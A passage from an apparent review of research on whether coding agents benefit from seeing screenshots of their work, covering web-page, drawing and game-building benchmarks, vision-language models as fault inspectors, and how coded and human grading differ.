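The operator increased the number of solved tasks by 28, from 244 to 272. It also clicks and types, so this gain combines the effects of seeing the program and using it. The fixer's screenshots added only about six solved tasks, which suggests that a description in words was enough for most faults the system could repair. But the screenshots raised the visual score by about as much as the operator had, perhaps because a slightly wrong spacing or shade is hard to describe in words.

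The paper's more detailed scores need some caution, because it gives the middle version and a different agent, Cursor, the same colour and click scores to two decimal places. At least one set is probably a copying error. The share of passed colour checks rose from 61.91 per cent in the first version to 75.93 per cent in the last.

Even with full visual feedback, the system failed more than 70 per cent of the tasks. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every step of its test, and the tests average nearly nine steps. An agent can fix several visible faults and still get no credit.

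### Drawing without seeing the canvas

In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-Astra write programs that draw pictures from 200 text prompts. The model received the results of running its code in both conditions, but in only one did it also see the current picture after each round of drawing. A vision-language model then answered a checklist of questions about each finished picture, such as whether it had the right objects, counts, text and layout.

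The drawings passed 83.0 per cent of the checks when the model worked blind and 85.6 per cent when it could see the canvas. This small difference is plausible because the model chooses most of the coordinates itself. If it draws a red circle at the centre of the canvas, the code already specifies the circle's position and colour. A web page is less predictable because the browser calculates most of the positions. A good blind drawing is therefore not strong evidence that the same model could lay out a page blind.

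More rounds also helped only slightly. With the canvas visible, quadrupling the budget raised the score from 85.6 to 86.8 per cent, and a vision-language model that compared the pictures as a whole did not clearly favour those from the longer runs.

In one test from the same study, GPT-6-Astra answered questions about images more accurately from code than from the picture the code produced. It first converted 200 images into SVG, a format that describes a picture as text. In separate sessions, it then answered one question about each image and was right 74.0 per cent of the time from the original image, 69.0 per cent from its own SVG code and 65.0 per cent from the rendered SVG. In one example, it correctly counted four buttons from the code but only three from the original photograph. The gap between code and rendered picture is only eight questions, but it is consistent with the problem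 seen with GPT-5.6-Sol's gears, where a model receives the right picture and misreads it.

The checklist doesn't measure how good a drawing looks. If the prompt only asked for a person, a model that noticed an awkward hand and redrew it would score no higher. The 2.6-point difference could therefore leave out much of what the model improved by looking.

### Measurements in place of screenshots

An agent with a screenshot still has to find the differences between the intended page and the one it built. *LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program should make this comparison instead.

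The task is to reproduce a web page from a picture. LiveWorkspace turns the picture into a structured description of each visible element's position, size, text and colours, and of how the elements are grouped and arranged within each group. After the agent's page runs in a browser, the system describes it in the same format, compares the two descriptions, and gives the agent the differences, with clues about which lines of code to change. For instance, the agent might learn that a heading starts 24 pixels from the left and should start at 40.

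For this to work, the system has to know which elements correspond. It pairs elements that contain the same text, even if they are far apart, and pairs the others if their overlap is at least half of the area they cover together. Suppose a picture should be 100 by 40 pixels, and the agent has placed it 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 40 = 3,200 square pixels and the area they cover together is 4,800, which gives 0.67, so the system pairs the two and can report the shift. At 40 pixels too far, the ratio is 2,400/5,600 = 0.43, so the system reports unmatched elements, although only the position is wrong.

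Xiao and colleagues compared this with a version that used ordinary screenshots as feedback. Both versions used GPT-5.2, with the same number of model calls and the same budget limits, and both could make up to three rounds of repairs. The scores, out of 100, average five measures of how closely the result resembles the original page:

| Method | Design2Code pages | ScreenBench pages |
|---|---|---|
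| One call to GPT-5.2, no feedback | 91.2 | 80.7 |
| Written analysis of the picture, then screenshot feedback | 91.8 | 81.2 |
| LiveWorkspace | 93.6 | 83.2 |

The extra analysis and up to three rounds of screenshot feedback raised the single-call score by only 0.6 and 0.5 points. LiveWorkspace added another 1.8 and 2.0 points within the same limits. Its largest gain on ScreenBench was in colour, from 85.2 to 90.6, which makes sense because a program can read a colour value exactly while a vision-language model has to estimate it.

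Much of the advantage may come from a more exact account of what to build, rather than from better checking. On 50 pages with no repairs, the structured description of the target led to a score of 94.53, compared with 91.13 for a written analysis. Separate repair experiments support a benefit from checking too. The list of differences raised the share of faults repaired, and the links to the code raised it further. LiveWorkspace also introduced fewer new faults than screenshot feedback did.

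When DeepSeek-V4 received the structured description instead of the picture, its first attempts scored 92.7 on Design2Code and 83.0 on ScreenBench. GPT-5.2, also without the picture, scored 97.1 on Design2Code when its description was taken from the original page's code, which made it more accurate. An agent that receives no images can therefore reproduce a page well if something else has measured the page for it. In ordinary development, there is often no finished page to measure, and somebody must first decide what the page should look like.

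### Sight as a source of requirements and as a check

The experiments used different tasks and scores, so the sizes of their gains are not directly comparable. Still, they differ in a way that explains much of the apparent disagreement:

| Experiment | Did both groups have the requirements? | What the screen group had in addition | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Web, application material | No | The requirements, and a view of the result | +42.0 |
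| Wang and colleagues, Web, source or instruction | Yes | A view of the result | 0.0 by success, +3 to +20 by correct repairs |
| Chi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Yes | Easier ways to view the result | +10.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | A view of the result, and mouse and keyboard control | +3.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | A view of the result | +2.6 |

The 42.0-point gain is evidence that agents can take requirements from a screen and implement them. This is useful because real requirements often exist only as a design or as the behaviour of a live service. But the gain doesn't measure how much an agent benefits from looking at its finished work. Most of the 48.6-point average reflects the benefit of being told what to build, rather than the value of visual checking.

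The two uses overlap in that benchmark. An agent that has read the gear drawing also has to check that its gears turn correctly, so some of the 42.0 points come from checking. One way to measure how many would be to describe the drawings in words to the code-only agents. Any remaining gap would come from seeing and using the application. Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

When both groups know the requirements, the average gain from seeing the screen is usually modest, but it varies by model. GPT-6-Astra doubled its successes on the Web tasks with the screen, and all its correct repairs there followed the rules, so the scoring problem doesn't affect its result. GPT-5.6-Terra also followed the rules, but made one fewer repair with the screen than without it. A weaker model may fail to trigger the fault, misread the screenshot or be unable to repair the fault it shows. Because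 models are improving quickly, an average gain of zero across eight of them is a poor predictor of the next model's gain.

Of the 22 Web tasks with no gain in credited successes, 16 involve either a map library or a canvas-drawing library. These mostly test what happens when a user drags, zooms or resizes something, and few resemble the white label on a white button. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about colour, legibility and stacking order, where looking at the page has the clearest advantage over reading the code.

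### What a coded grader can register

The hidden tests of Wang and colleagues and the Godot scripts of Chi and colleagues are programs, so an improvement that a user would notice changes the score only if somebody wrote a test for it.

Suppose that seeing the screen lets an agent repair one visible fault on each of 20 pages out of 100, but the hidden tests cover the faults on only five of those pages. The measured gain can be at most 5 points, even though 20 pages look better. The tests can also miss new damage. An agent could spoil a page's colours while repairing its buttons and still get full marks if the tests don't check colour.

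The choice of tasks adds to this effect. Wang and colleagues accept a task only if the faulty program fails its tests and a correct repair passes them. This is good practice, but it excludes faults that a person would recognise immediately but nobody knows how to test with code. In the Godot tasks, the instructions often give the exact values that the scripts check. One task specifies a collision rectangle of 66 by 24 pixels at position (7, 44), so that it fits closely around a character's feet. An agent can copy these numbers without looking at the character. If the agent looked and found a better position for the rectangle, it could fail the test.

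Coded tests can still detect visual improvements that the people who wrote them anticipated. In one of the Web tasks, a ring-shaped chart does not fit its container, and the tests measure the ring in four layouts on three boards. In a word game, the tests check 24 points in a browser, including whether the completed row keeps its colours through an animation. After its first edit, one agent replayed the game's ending, saw the colours disappear, changed the code again and passed. GPT-5.4's gain of 10.9 points also came entirely from coded tests.

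Liu and colleagues grade with scripts that use the accessibility tree to find and click elements, a check that compares colours on the screen, and a trained image model that scores the layout. The colour check accepts any colour within a distance of 80 from the target in RGB space. The distance between white (255, 255, 255) and a light grey (209, 209, 209) is √(3 × 46²) = 79.7, so the grey passes when the target is white. An agent that noticed and corrected the difference would not score higher on that check.

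The image model can detect faults that nobody listed in advance, but it also makes errors. In testing, its scores differed from the intended ones by about 0.09 on average, while each step of visual feedback changed the average score by only about 0.02. Averaging over 984 tasks largely cancels random errors, but it would not remove a consistent preference for certain layouts. The intended scores also came from a formula that subtracts points for damage deliberately added to a page, and nobody has shown that users would rank the pages in the same order. Zhou and colleagues avoid the fixed formula by using a general vision-language model as the grader, but their results then depend on how accurately such models spot faults.

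## Accuracy studies: models as inspectors of interfaces

Researchers use two methods to measure how often a vision-language model misjudges screenshots. In the first, they seed faults, as they would to evaluate a test suite, and count how many the model finds. They know the right answers, but the faults they choose may be easier or harder to find than those that agents produce. In the second, a rater study, people and the model judge the same pages, and the researchers count how often they agree. Rater studies can cover qualities that nobody can seed, such as whether a page is easy to use, but people also disagree with one another, which limits how much agreement a model can reach.

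### Recall, false alarms and agreement beyond chance

Suppose a model inspects 100 screenshots, 20 of which have a fault:

| | Faulty screenshots | Clean screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a fault | 12 | 16 |
| Model reports none | 8 | 64 |

Recall is the share of faulty screenshots that the model flags, here 12/20, or 60 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean screenshots that it flags, 16/80, or 20 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged screenshots that are faulty, 12/28, or 43 per cent. The model is three times as likely to flag a faulty screenshot as a clean one, but most of the screenshots it flags are clean because there are four times as many clean screenshots as faulty ones.

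The model gives the right verdict on 76 screenshots. A model that passed everything would be right on 80, so raw agreement can make a useless inspector look good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the model flagged 28 screenshots at random, it would be right on 0.28 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.80 = 63.2 per cent of them on average, so:

> kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.760 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632) = 0.35

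A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The model that passes everything gets 0.

### Faults on still screens

*ScreenProof* tests models from late 2026. To create a fault, a program changes one element in a page's code and records where that element appears. The model receives only the screenshot and must draw a box around each fault. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The main test has 2,765 phone screenshots, 607 of them without faults. Some faults would be wrong on any page, such as overlapping elements or faint text. Others are style inconsistencies, where an element looks different from similar ones on its page.

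| Model | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% |

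If an agent sent Gemini 4 Argon 200 screenshots, ten of them with one fault each, it could expect the model to find about four of the faults and wrongly flag about 34 clean screens. The agent would then have to investigate every report, and a pass would still be weak evidence that a particular screen was good.

ProofJudge, a small model, has an advantage in this test because the researchers trained it on faults made by the same program. On 600 real Android screenshots from the older OwlEye collection, Gemini 4 Argon was correct on about 84 per cent and ProofJudge on about 73 per cent. Half of those screenshots had display faults.

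Some of the seeded labels are also wrong. One of the researchers checked 481 items by hand and found 85 mislabelled, for instance because a change was invisible. Excluding these barely changed the scores.

A separate test of 367 text faults shows how much recall depends on the kind of fault:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | gpt-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word broken in the middle | 86% | 100% | 98% |
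| Text cut short although there is room | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Lines of text touching | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Short label wrapped onto a second line | 43% | 26% | 43% |
| Last word or character alone on a line | 22% | 25% | 55% |
| Letters touching | 17% | 27% | 73% |
| Clean pages flagged | 32% | 49% | 80% |

Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults, but it also flagged four out of five clean pages. It flagged 96 per cent of pages where the researchers had changed the spacing of all similar elements in the same way, which kept the pages consistent.

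Icons from another design system were the hardest style faults to find in the main test, with recall between 5 and 19 per cent. Of the 43 that look normal on their page, Claude Opus 5.5 found 3 and the other four general models found none. Gemini 4 Argon did much better on changed corners, finding 53 per cent of them.

*Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on split and folded phone screens. YOLO, a conventional image detector, found 83.2 per cent of missing images and 82.0 per cent of "null" values, but only 65.2 per cent of text overlaps and 68.0 per cent of cut-off texts. A model can usually recognise a broken image or the word "null" without context, but it may miss a cut-off label that looks complete if it isn't given the intended text.

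### Faults in game footage

Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameQA-Bench*, tested 16 models on nine tasks from game testing. The best result varied widely by task:

| Task | Highest accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a still image contains a glitch | 82.8% | GPT-4o |
| Say whether a video contains a glitch | 78.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Describe a glitch in an image for a bug report | 54.0% | GPT-4o |
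| Answer detailed questions about a scene | 53.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Compare an image with an approved one, ignoring permitted changes | 45.2% | o4-mini |
| Answer detailed questions about menus and other interface elements | 40.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Find when a glitch starts in a 50-second video | 36.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The models most often missed unnatural body poses, objects that slightly pass through each other, and faults that take common sense to notice, such as a character gripping a gun that isn't there. They also reported objects passing through each other when none did. Gemma 3 labelled nearly every image faulty, so its recall was 100 per cent, but it labelled less than 2 per cent of the clean images correctly.

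In the timing task, an answer is correct if it falls within five seconds of the start of the glitch. This window covers up to ten seconds of a 50-second video, so a random guess would be correct up to a fifth of the time. GPT-4.1 detected a glitch in 72 of the 100 videos but timed only 19 of those correctly (26 per cent), not much better than guessing.

A picture of the normal scene helps models notice what is missing. Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026), in *RefGlitch-Bench*, added five kinds of glitch to a shooting game made in Godot. GPT-5 passed a picture of a robot without its right arm, then found the fault when it also received an earlier picture of the whole robot. The test had 500 faulty and 500 clean frames. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall:

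| Model | Recall, one frame | Recall, with a clean reference | False alarms, one frame | False alarms, with a clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 64% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 76% | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61% | 98% | 26% | 71% |

The reference helped GPT-5 but moderately increased its false alarms. With the reference, Gemini 3 Flash found almost every glitch but apparently also treated many harmless differences as faults.

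People chose these references. Yu and colleagues instead had the software choose an earlier frame from real game videos as the reference. It caught 91 per cent of glitchy frames but also flagged 71 per cent of clean ones. A third of the references it chose contained a glitch, which raised the false alarm rate from 58 to 84 per cent.

At the games company Electronic Arts, automated overnight tests produce hours of video that hardly anyone watches. In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini 19,738 frames from 41 hours of this footage. It flagged 2,002 of them as showing bugs, and about half of its reports were right. Nearly half of the detected bugs were on-screen error messages, which ordinary text recognition could have found.

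The study does not report recall, but its other figures suggest that the model missed many faults. An accuracy of 72 per cent implies about 5,500 wrong verdicts, only about 1,000 of them false alarms. This estimate is rough because the published rates are averages per video. Still, a list of 2,002 candidate frames is useful to a company that would otherwise review almost none of the footage.

All of these game results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

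### Agents that operate the page

Some inspectors click and type before they give a verdict. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, compared such an agent with models that only read the code. They used 502 cases, each asking whether a web page supports a particular task. The published rates imply that about 279 of the features worked and 223 did not, which gives these error rates:

| Inspector | Evidence | Working features rejected | Broken features accepted |
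|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Operates the page | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reads the code | 10% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reads the code | 7% | 51% |

UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-4.1 had the same overall accuracy, 75.1 per cent, but made different mistakes. GPT-4.1 often found code that looked relevant and treated it as working. UI-TARS-1.5 sometimes failed to navigate the page or misread its state, then reported a working feature as broken. For a coding agent checking whether its page is finished, missing a fault is the more serious mistake, though a false report of a broken feature may lead it to rewrite working code.

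Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FRONTALK*, compared three kinds of inspector with human judgments on 218 tests of generated websites:

| Inspector | Agreement, all tests | Agreement, design tests | Agreement, functionality tests | Kappa, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees screenshots | 70.4% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 0.39 |
| Reads the code | 72.5% | 68.9% | 76.7% | 0.42 |
| Operates the site | 80.6% | 78.4% | 83.0% | 0.59 |

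Operating the site helped with design as well as functionality, probably because design tests include effects such as a button changing colour under the pointer. The false-positive rate also fell, from 19.0 per cent for the code reader to 12.2 per cent. Agreement with the human raters was lower, at 69.3 per cent, on the question of which of two sites was more usable, where people often disagree.

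### Ranking pages against human preference

In the main part of Li and colleagues' study, models compared 654 pairs of web pages and chose the better page in each pair or declared a tie. The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the expert labels on 70.3 per cent of the pairs, and people agreed with them on 84.6 per cent. Always choosing the second page would have matched the labels on 42 per cent.

The human ceiling depends on whether the judges have a checklist for each task. Without checklists, two of the experts agreed on only 65 per cent of 100 pairs. With them, agreement on a sample of 50 rose to 92 per cent. Most of the earlier disagreement involved ties, and the experts agreed on 91.3 per cent of pairs when ties were left out. The experts matched the original users' choices only 53 per cent of the time, so a model that predicts the expert labels well may still predict a particular user's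 preferences poorly.

The models relied mainly on code, even when they also had screenshots. GPT-4.1 scored 69.6 per cent from the code alone and 70.3 per cent from the code and opening screenshots together. It scored 60.6 per cent from the screenshots alone. A model said to have "looked at" two pages may therefore have judged them almost entirely by their source code.

An agent that planned tests, ran them and summarised the results did worse, agreeing with the experts on 60.6 per cent of the pairs. Mistakes in the plan carried through the tests to the verdict. The agent's design resembles that of RealDevWorld (Bian and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation system that operates generated software. ArtifactsBench, another 2025 benchmark, evaluates moving visual effects, but according to Li and colleagues it does not assess changes caused by a user's live input.

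### Sources of error

Models may miss small faults because screenshots lose detail when an image service shrinks them. *ScreenProof*'s weakest touching-letters fault reduces the spacing by 0.08 of the font size, which is 1.3 pixels per letter in 16-pixel text before any shrinking. Gemini 4 Argon found 3 per cent of these faults and gpt-6.1-sol found 9 per cent. Wu and colleagues let their inspector crop and compare full-resolution screenshots, but this raised its agreement with people by only 0.4 points, about one test in 218.

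**Weak use of position.** An inspector also has to tell which element a visible feature belongs to. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) gave 19 models instructions that identify an element by its relation to others, such as being above or inside them. No model pointed to the right element more than 32 per cent of the time, and most answers pointed to neither of the two candidate elements. A model may therefore notice a fault but place it on the wrong element. It can also miss a fault that it would recognise if someone pointed it out. In *ScreenProof*, Gemini 4 Argon found only about two in five seeded faults on unmarked screens, but it named the defect in 59 of 70 cases when a red box marked the place.

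Taesiri and colleagues gave most models one frame per second of video, so a flicker lasting a tenth of a second had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any frame. More frames help only if the model connects them. *TempGlitch* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes glitches visible in a single frame from those that become evident only through changes across frames, such as a character falling through a platform. A model may see the relevant frames and still not link them. In one example from *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026), a model reported two appearances of one recurring glitch as separate faults.

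**Failed navigation mistaken for a broken feature.** *WebVIA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an inspector that passes a page only if it can complete every task in a set. If such an inspector rejected 30 per cent of working features, as UI-TARS-1.5 did, and its errors were independent, it would pass a fully working page with five tasks only 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). When the inspector gets lost, it could return "test not completed" instead of rejecting the feature. A script or a person could then try the click again before anyone changed the code.

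The models that read code accepted broken features, which suggests that a model will judge a button to work if it has read the button's click handler. Instructions can also make an inspector too literal. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, the specification required a row for rating "Demonstration" and the page had one for rating "Presentation". People accepted the row as equivalent, but the model and the agent both rejected it, although they had been instructed to accept equivalent features.

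Stricter prompts may not solve these problems. *GUITestScape* (2026) instructs its inspector to report only clear, describable faults that it can locate on the screen. But Li and colleagues told their models to ignore the order of the two pages, and GPT-4.1 still gave inconsistent verdicts on about one pair in six when the researchers swapped the pages.

### Does a separate inspector help?

*ScreenProof* includes a repair experiment that tests the value of a second model's findings. It uses 85 pages with one style fault each and 40 clean pages. In every condition, gpt-6.1-sol receives the page's code and screenshot, and the researchers vary the hint:

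| Hint | Faults repaired | Clean pages changed |
|---|---|---|
| None: fix whatever does not match the rest of the page | 95% | 12% |
| The true fault, where there is one | 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon's findings | 55% | 15% |
| ProofJudge's findings | 25% | 0% |

The second model's findings made the repairs worse. gpt-6.1-sol had instructions to fix only the reported problems that were real, so when the inspector missed the fault or reported the wrong element, the real fault stayed. These faults also suited a model that reads code, because the right corner radius, colour or surface appeared elsewhere on the same page. gpt-6.1-sol had not written the pages, so the experiment does not show how well a model finds mistakes in its own work.

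Wu and colleagues tested critics that used the same model as the coding agent. GPT-4o built websites over ten rounds of requests and passed 56.0 per cent of the final tests without a critic. It passed 58.8 per cent with a critic that read the conversation but could not access the site, and 65.3 per cent with a critic that operated the site. It passed 62.3 per cent without a critic when the prompt repeated all the earlier requests. In this study, giving the critic access to the running site helped more than adding a separate critic without access.

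In Lu and colleagues' study of Electronic Arts footage, a second model reviewed each verdict along with the frame and the first model's reasons. This review doubled the cost. When GPT-4.1 mini reviewed its own verdicts, precision fell from 50 to 47 per cent. When GPT-5 mini reviewed them instead, precision rose to 55 per cent, although GPT-5 mini had reached only 35 per cent when it inspected the frames alone.

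None of these experiments compares the agent that wrote a program with a fresh copy of the same model given the same screenshots and tools. They therefore can't separate the benefit of an independent inspector from the benefit of better evidence or a more suitable model.

Inspectors can also work in sequence. When gpt-6.1-sol inspected only the screens that ProofJudge had flagged, it flagged 1 per cent of clean real screens instead of 38 per cent. Its recall fell from 37 to 28 per cent, because it never received the faulty screens that ProofJudge had missed.

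## Benchmarks graded by play: building a complete game

A repair task starts from a program that already runs and may need only one correct change. An agent that builds a complete game from a description has to write the title screen, controls, rules, enemies, levels, score display, ending and restart button. If a game needs ten such parts and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, all ten will work in about 35 per cent of games (0.9¹⁰).

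Parts that work separately can also fail together. A door that opens for a player with a key passes its test, and so does an enemy that drops the key when defeated. But if the enemy stands on a ledge that the player can't reach, the player can't finish the level. The tutorial exercises in GameDevBench, in which an agent changes one part of an existing project, do not test for this kind of fault.

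### Godot games graded from replayed inputs

*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 140 descriptions of 2D games to build, in 15 genres. One describes a dark-fantasy battle on a grid, with a title screen, a briefing, several battlefields and a result screen that lets the player start again. The agent has two hours, a copy of Godot, a library of free art and a tool that takes screenshots of the game.

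Along with the game, the agent submits one to ten demonstrations, which are lists of timed key presses and mouse clicks lasting up to 20 seconds. The grading software starts a fresh copy of the game for each list, replays the inputs and records the screen. GPT-5.5 then receives two frames per second and scores each requirement on a hidden list from 0 to 1. The final score combines four category averages:

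> score = B × (0.15 × mechanics + 0.35 × content + 0.15 × functional visuals + 0.35 × art)

B is 1 if the game starts and has at least one valid demonstration, and 0 otherwise. "Functional visuals" covers whether a player can tell from the screen what is happening.

| Model | Overall | Mechanics | Content | Functional visuals | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.46% | 55.34% | 39.48% | 42.78% | 36.86% |
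| GPT-5.5 | 39.49% | 54.36% | 38.61% | 41.84% | 32.94% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.65% | 39.76% | 28.07% | 33.66% | 27.99% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 24.10% | 32.33% | 22.59% | 27.45% | 20.65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.29% | 25.23% | 17.80% | 21.14% | 14.59% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10.95% | 14.27% | 9.92% | 14.92% | 8.85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.15% | 2.25% | 1.69% | 1.97% | 2.63% |

These models date from June 2026 or earlier, and several have stronger successors, so the scores do not describe current agents.

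The best score, 41 per cent, also isn't the share of games that were playable. In the battle game, a mechanic that works perfectly but appears as plain coloured shapes earns at most half its points. If every requirement in the first three categories lost half its points this way and the art earned none, a fully working game would score 32.5 per cent.

Most often, the agents built a recognisable set of rules without enough game around it. Five of the seven models, including the four best, scored highest on mechanics and lower on varied levels, readable feedback and a consistent look. Some agents also failed to finish the submission. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often ignored the instructions for demonstrations, which helps explain its very low score. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored zero on five tasks because it built games that started but submitted no demonstrations. It made a median of 128 tool calls per task,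 but its number of calls barely correlated with its score (0.016).

### How often the agents looked

Kimi K2.6 inspected the rendered screen 2,998 times over the 140 tasks, an average of 21.4 times per task. In the battle game, it found from the pictures that units were out of line with the grid and that the selected unit had no highlight, then worked on both faults. Luo and colleagues conclude that looking helps agents find faults that the source code does not reveal. This case supports their conclusion, but the totals for the three strongest models do not show that more looking leads to better games:

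| Model | Screen inspections per task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.4 | 30.65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | 41.46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9 | 39.49% |

The models differ in many ways besides how often they look. An agent may also look more often because its game is going badly. The count includes screenshots that the model misread or ignored. The researchers did not run the same model on the same tasks with and without the screenshot tool, so they could not measure the effect of looking.

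A similar pattern appears in *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), where six models rebuilt small browser games after playing them. Grok 4.5 took 74 screenshots per game and scored 27.9 out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.8 took 23 and scored 71.6.

### Games that people play before rating

*AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,001 commercial games for agents to imitate. For each task, an agent builds a small 3D browser game with the original's central mechanics but new characters, art and code. The main study covers 135 of these tasks, and 63 selected players gave 11,794 valid ratings to 979 playable versions, at least ten per version.

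Each player first read about the commercial game and watched a video of it. The player then tried the agent's version, without knowing which model had made it, and rated from 0 to 100, in steps of five, how much of the original's quality it achieved. A rating below 50 means the version is clearly worse than similar games. Ratings from 50 to 74 mean it is recognisably playable but has clear gaps, and ratings from 75 upwards mean it comes close to the original within its smaller scope.

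No model averaged 50 on any group of tasks. On the 15 "challenge" tasks, where the newest models were tested, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48.07 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 45.01. Scores can rise quickly between versions. On the 30 easy tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.17 and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 40.94.

The researchers also used an agent running GPT-6 Astra to test every game in a browser against 41 checks, such as whether the picture is blank, the keys respond, the score changes and the game restarts. The 979 versions averaged 84.84 out of 100 on this checklist but 39.86 from the players. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.174, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and it was 0.025 among the 715 versions that scored at least 80 on the checklist. The checklist can identify games that do not run, but it is a poor guide to which of the running games are better.

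One racing game steered left when the player pressed right. It would pass a check that the keys respond and have different effects, but a player would notice the problem at the first bend. The agent corrected the steering after receiving players' comments.

### Player comments and automatic reports

The same team tested which kind of feedback helps an agent improve a game. GPT-6 Astra built first versions for the 15 challenge tasks in two harnesses, Codex and OpenCode, then revised each of the 30 games over three more rounds. The researchers ran this process separately with four kinds of feedback:

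- General instructions, such as "add levels" or "polish the visuals".
- Automatic reports with the checklist score and the failed or unverified checks.
- Short critiques from experienced developers.
- Players' ratings and a summary of their comments.

| Feedback | Change in player rating, Codex | Change in player rating, OpenCode | Average change in checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | +0.13 | −0.62 | +2.30 |
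| Automatic reports | −3.72 | −2.97 | +3.97 |
| Developers' critiques | +3.88 | +2.55 | +2.51 |
| Players' feedback | +5.19 | +4.93 | +2.93 |

After the fourth round, games revised with players' feedback scored higher than games revised with automatic reports, by 8.92 points in Codex and 7.89 in OpenCode. Part of this difference may come from raters recognising their own suggestions. Of the 420 final ratings for the games revised with players' feedback, 159 came from people who had given feedback on an earlier version of the same game. When the researchers excluded such people from both groups, the differences fell to 3.67 points in Codex and 5.01 in OpenCode. These are better estimates of what a new player would notice, and each is about one step on the rating scale.

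The automatic reports raised the checklist score most but made the games worse for players. One likely reason is that the first versions already scored about 88 on the checklist, so the reports had few faults left to identify, and an agent repairing those could damage something the checklist did not measure. The players' separate ratings of stability, playability, visuals and feedback fit this explanation. Across the 30 games, 88 of the 120 rated aspects started at a middle grade or better. After three rounds of automatic reports, 60 of those 88 aspects were still at that level, compared with 80 after three rounds of players' feedback.

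The comparison covers only one model and 15 tasks. Even with players' feedback, the final games averaged 44.92 in Codex and 46.77 in OpenCode, both below the level described on the scale as recognisably playable.

### A reviewer trained on players' ratings

The ratings took 321 hours of play, so the team also trained two small models to predict them. The table gives each reviewer's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the players' score on the 100-point scale. The development and test sets each cover 25 commercial games that are not in the training set.

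| Reviewer | What it scores | Error, development set | Error, test set | Rank correlation, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRA-35B, trained | Frames from a person's play | 6.92 | 7.45 | 0.383 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no added training | The same frames | 25.43 | 24.82 | 0.381 |
| GRA-GRPO-9B, trained | Its own play | 7.58 | 7.85 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no added training | Its own play | 33.75 | 34.62 | 0.268 |

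On the test set, GRA-35B's error was less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's, but the two ranked the games about equally well. Suppose players give three games 35, 40 and 45. A reviewer that gives all three 40 has an average error of 3.3 but doesn't rank them. A reviewer that gives them 60, 65 and 70 puts them in the right order despite an average error of 25. GRA-35B's low error may come largely from learning the usual range of scores for generated games.

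When an agent is choosing between two versions of its game, the order in which they rank matters more. The team tested this on pairs in which players had clearly judged one version better. GRA-35B chose the better version 77 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 76 per cent. GRA-GRPO-9B, which played the games itself, chose correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

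### Rebuilding a game by playing it

In *GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a running game instead of a description and has to build a copy in Godot. It can see the original through screenshots and play it with a keyboard and mouse, but can't read its code. The benchmark has 100 open-source games, from *2048* to 3D racing games, and 10,630 hidden scoring criteria.

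After the agent submits its copy, the same system plays set scenarios in it without changing the code. A video judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, compares recordings of this play with recordings of the original. As a check on the criteria, GPT-6.1-Sol also played the same scenarios in the originals, which earned full points.

Agents could test their copies by running them, simulating inputs and taking screenshots. The table shows how much they did this, and how often they went back to the original between two tests of the copy:

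| Model | Score out of 100 | Longest play of the original, median | Tests of the copy per game | Revisions that included a return to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 55.12 | 85 s | 6.2 | 40% |
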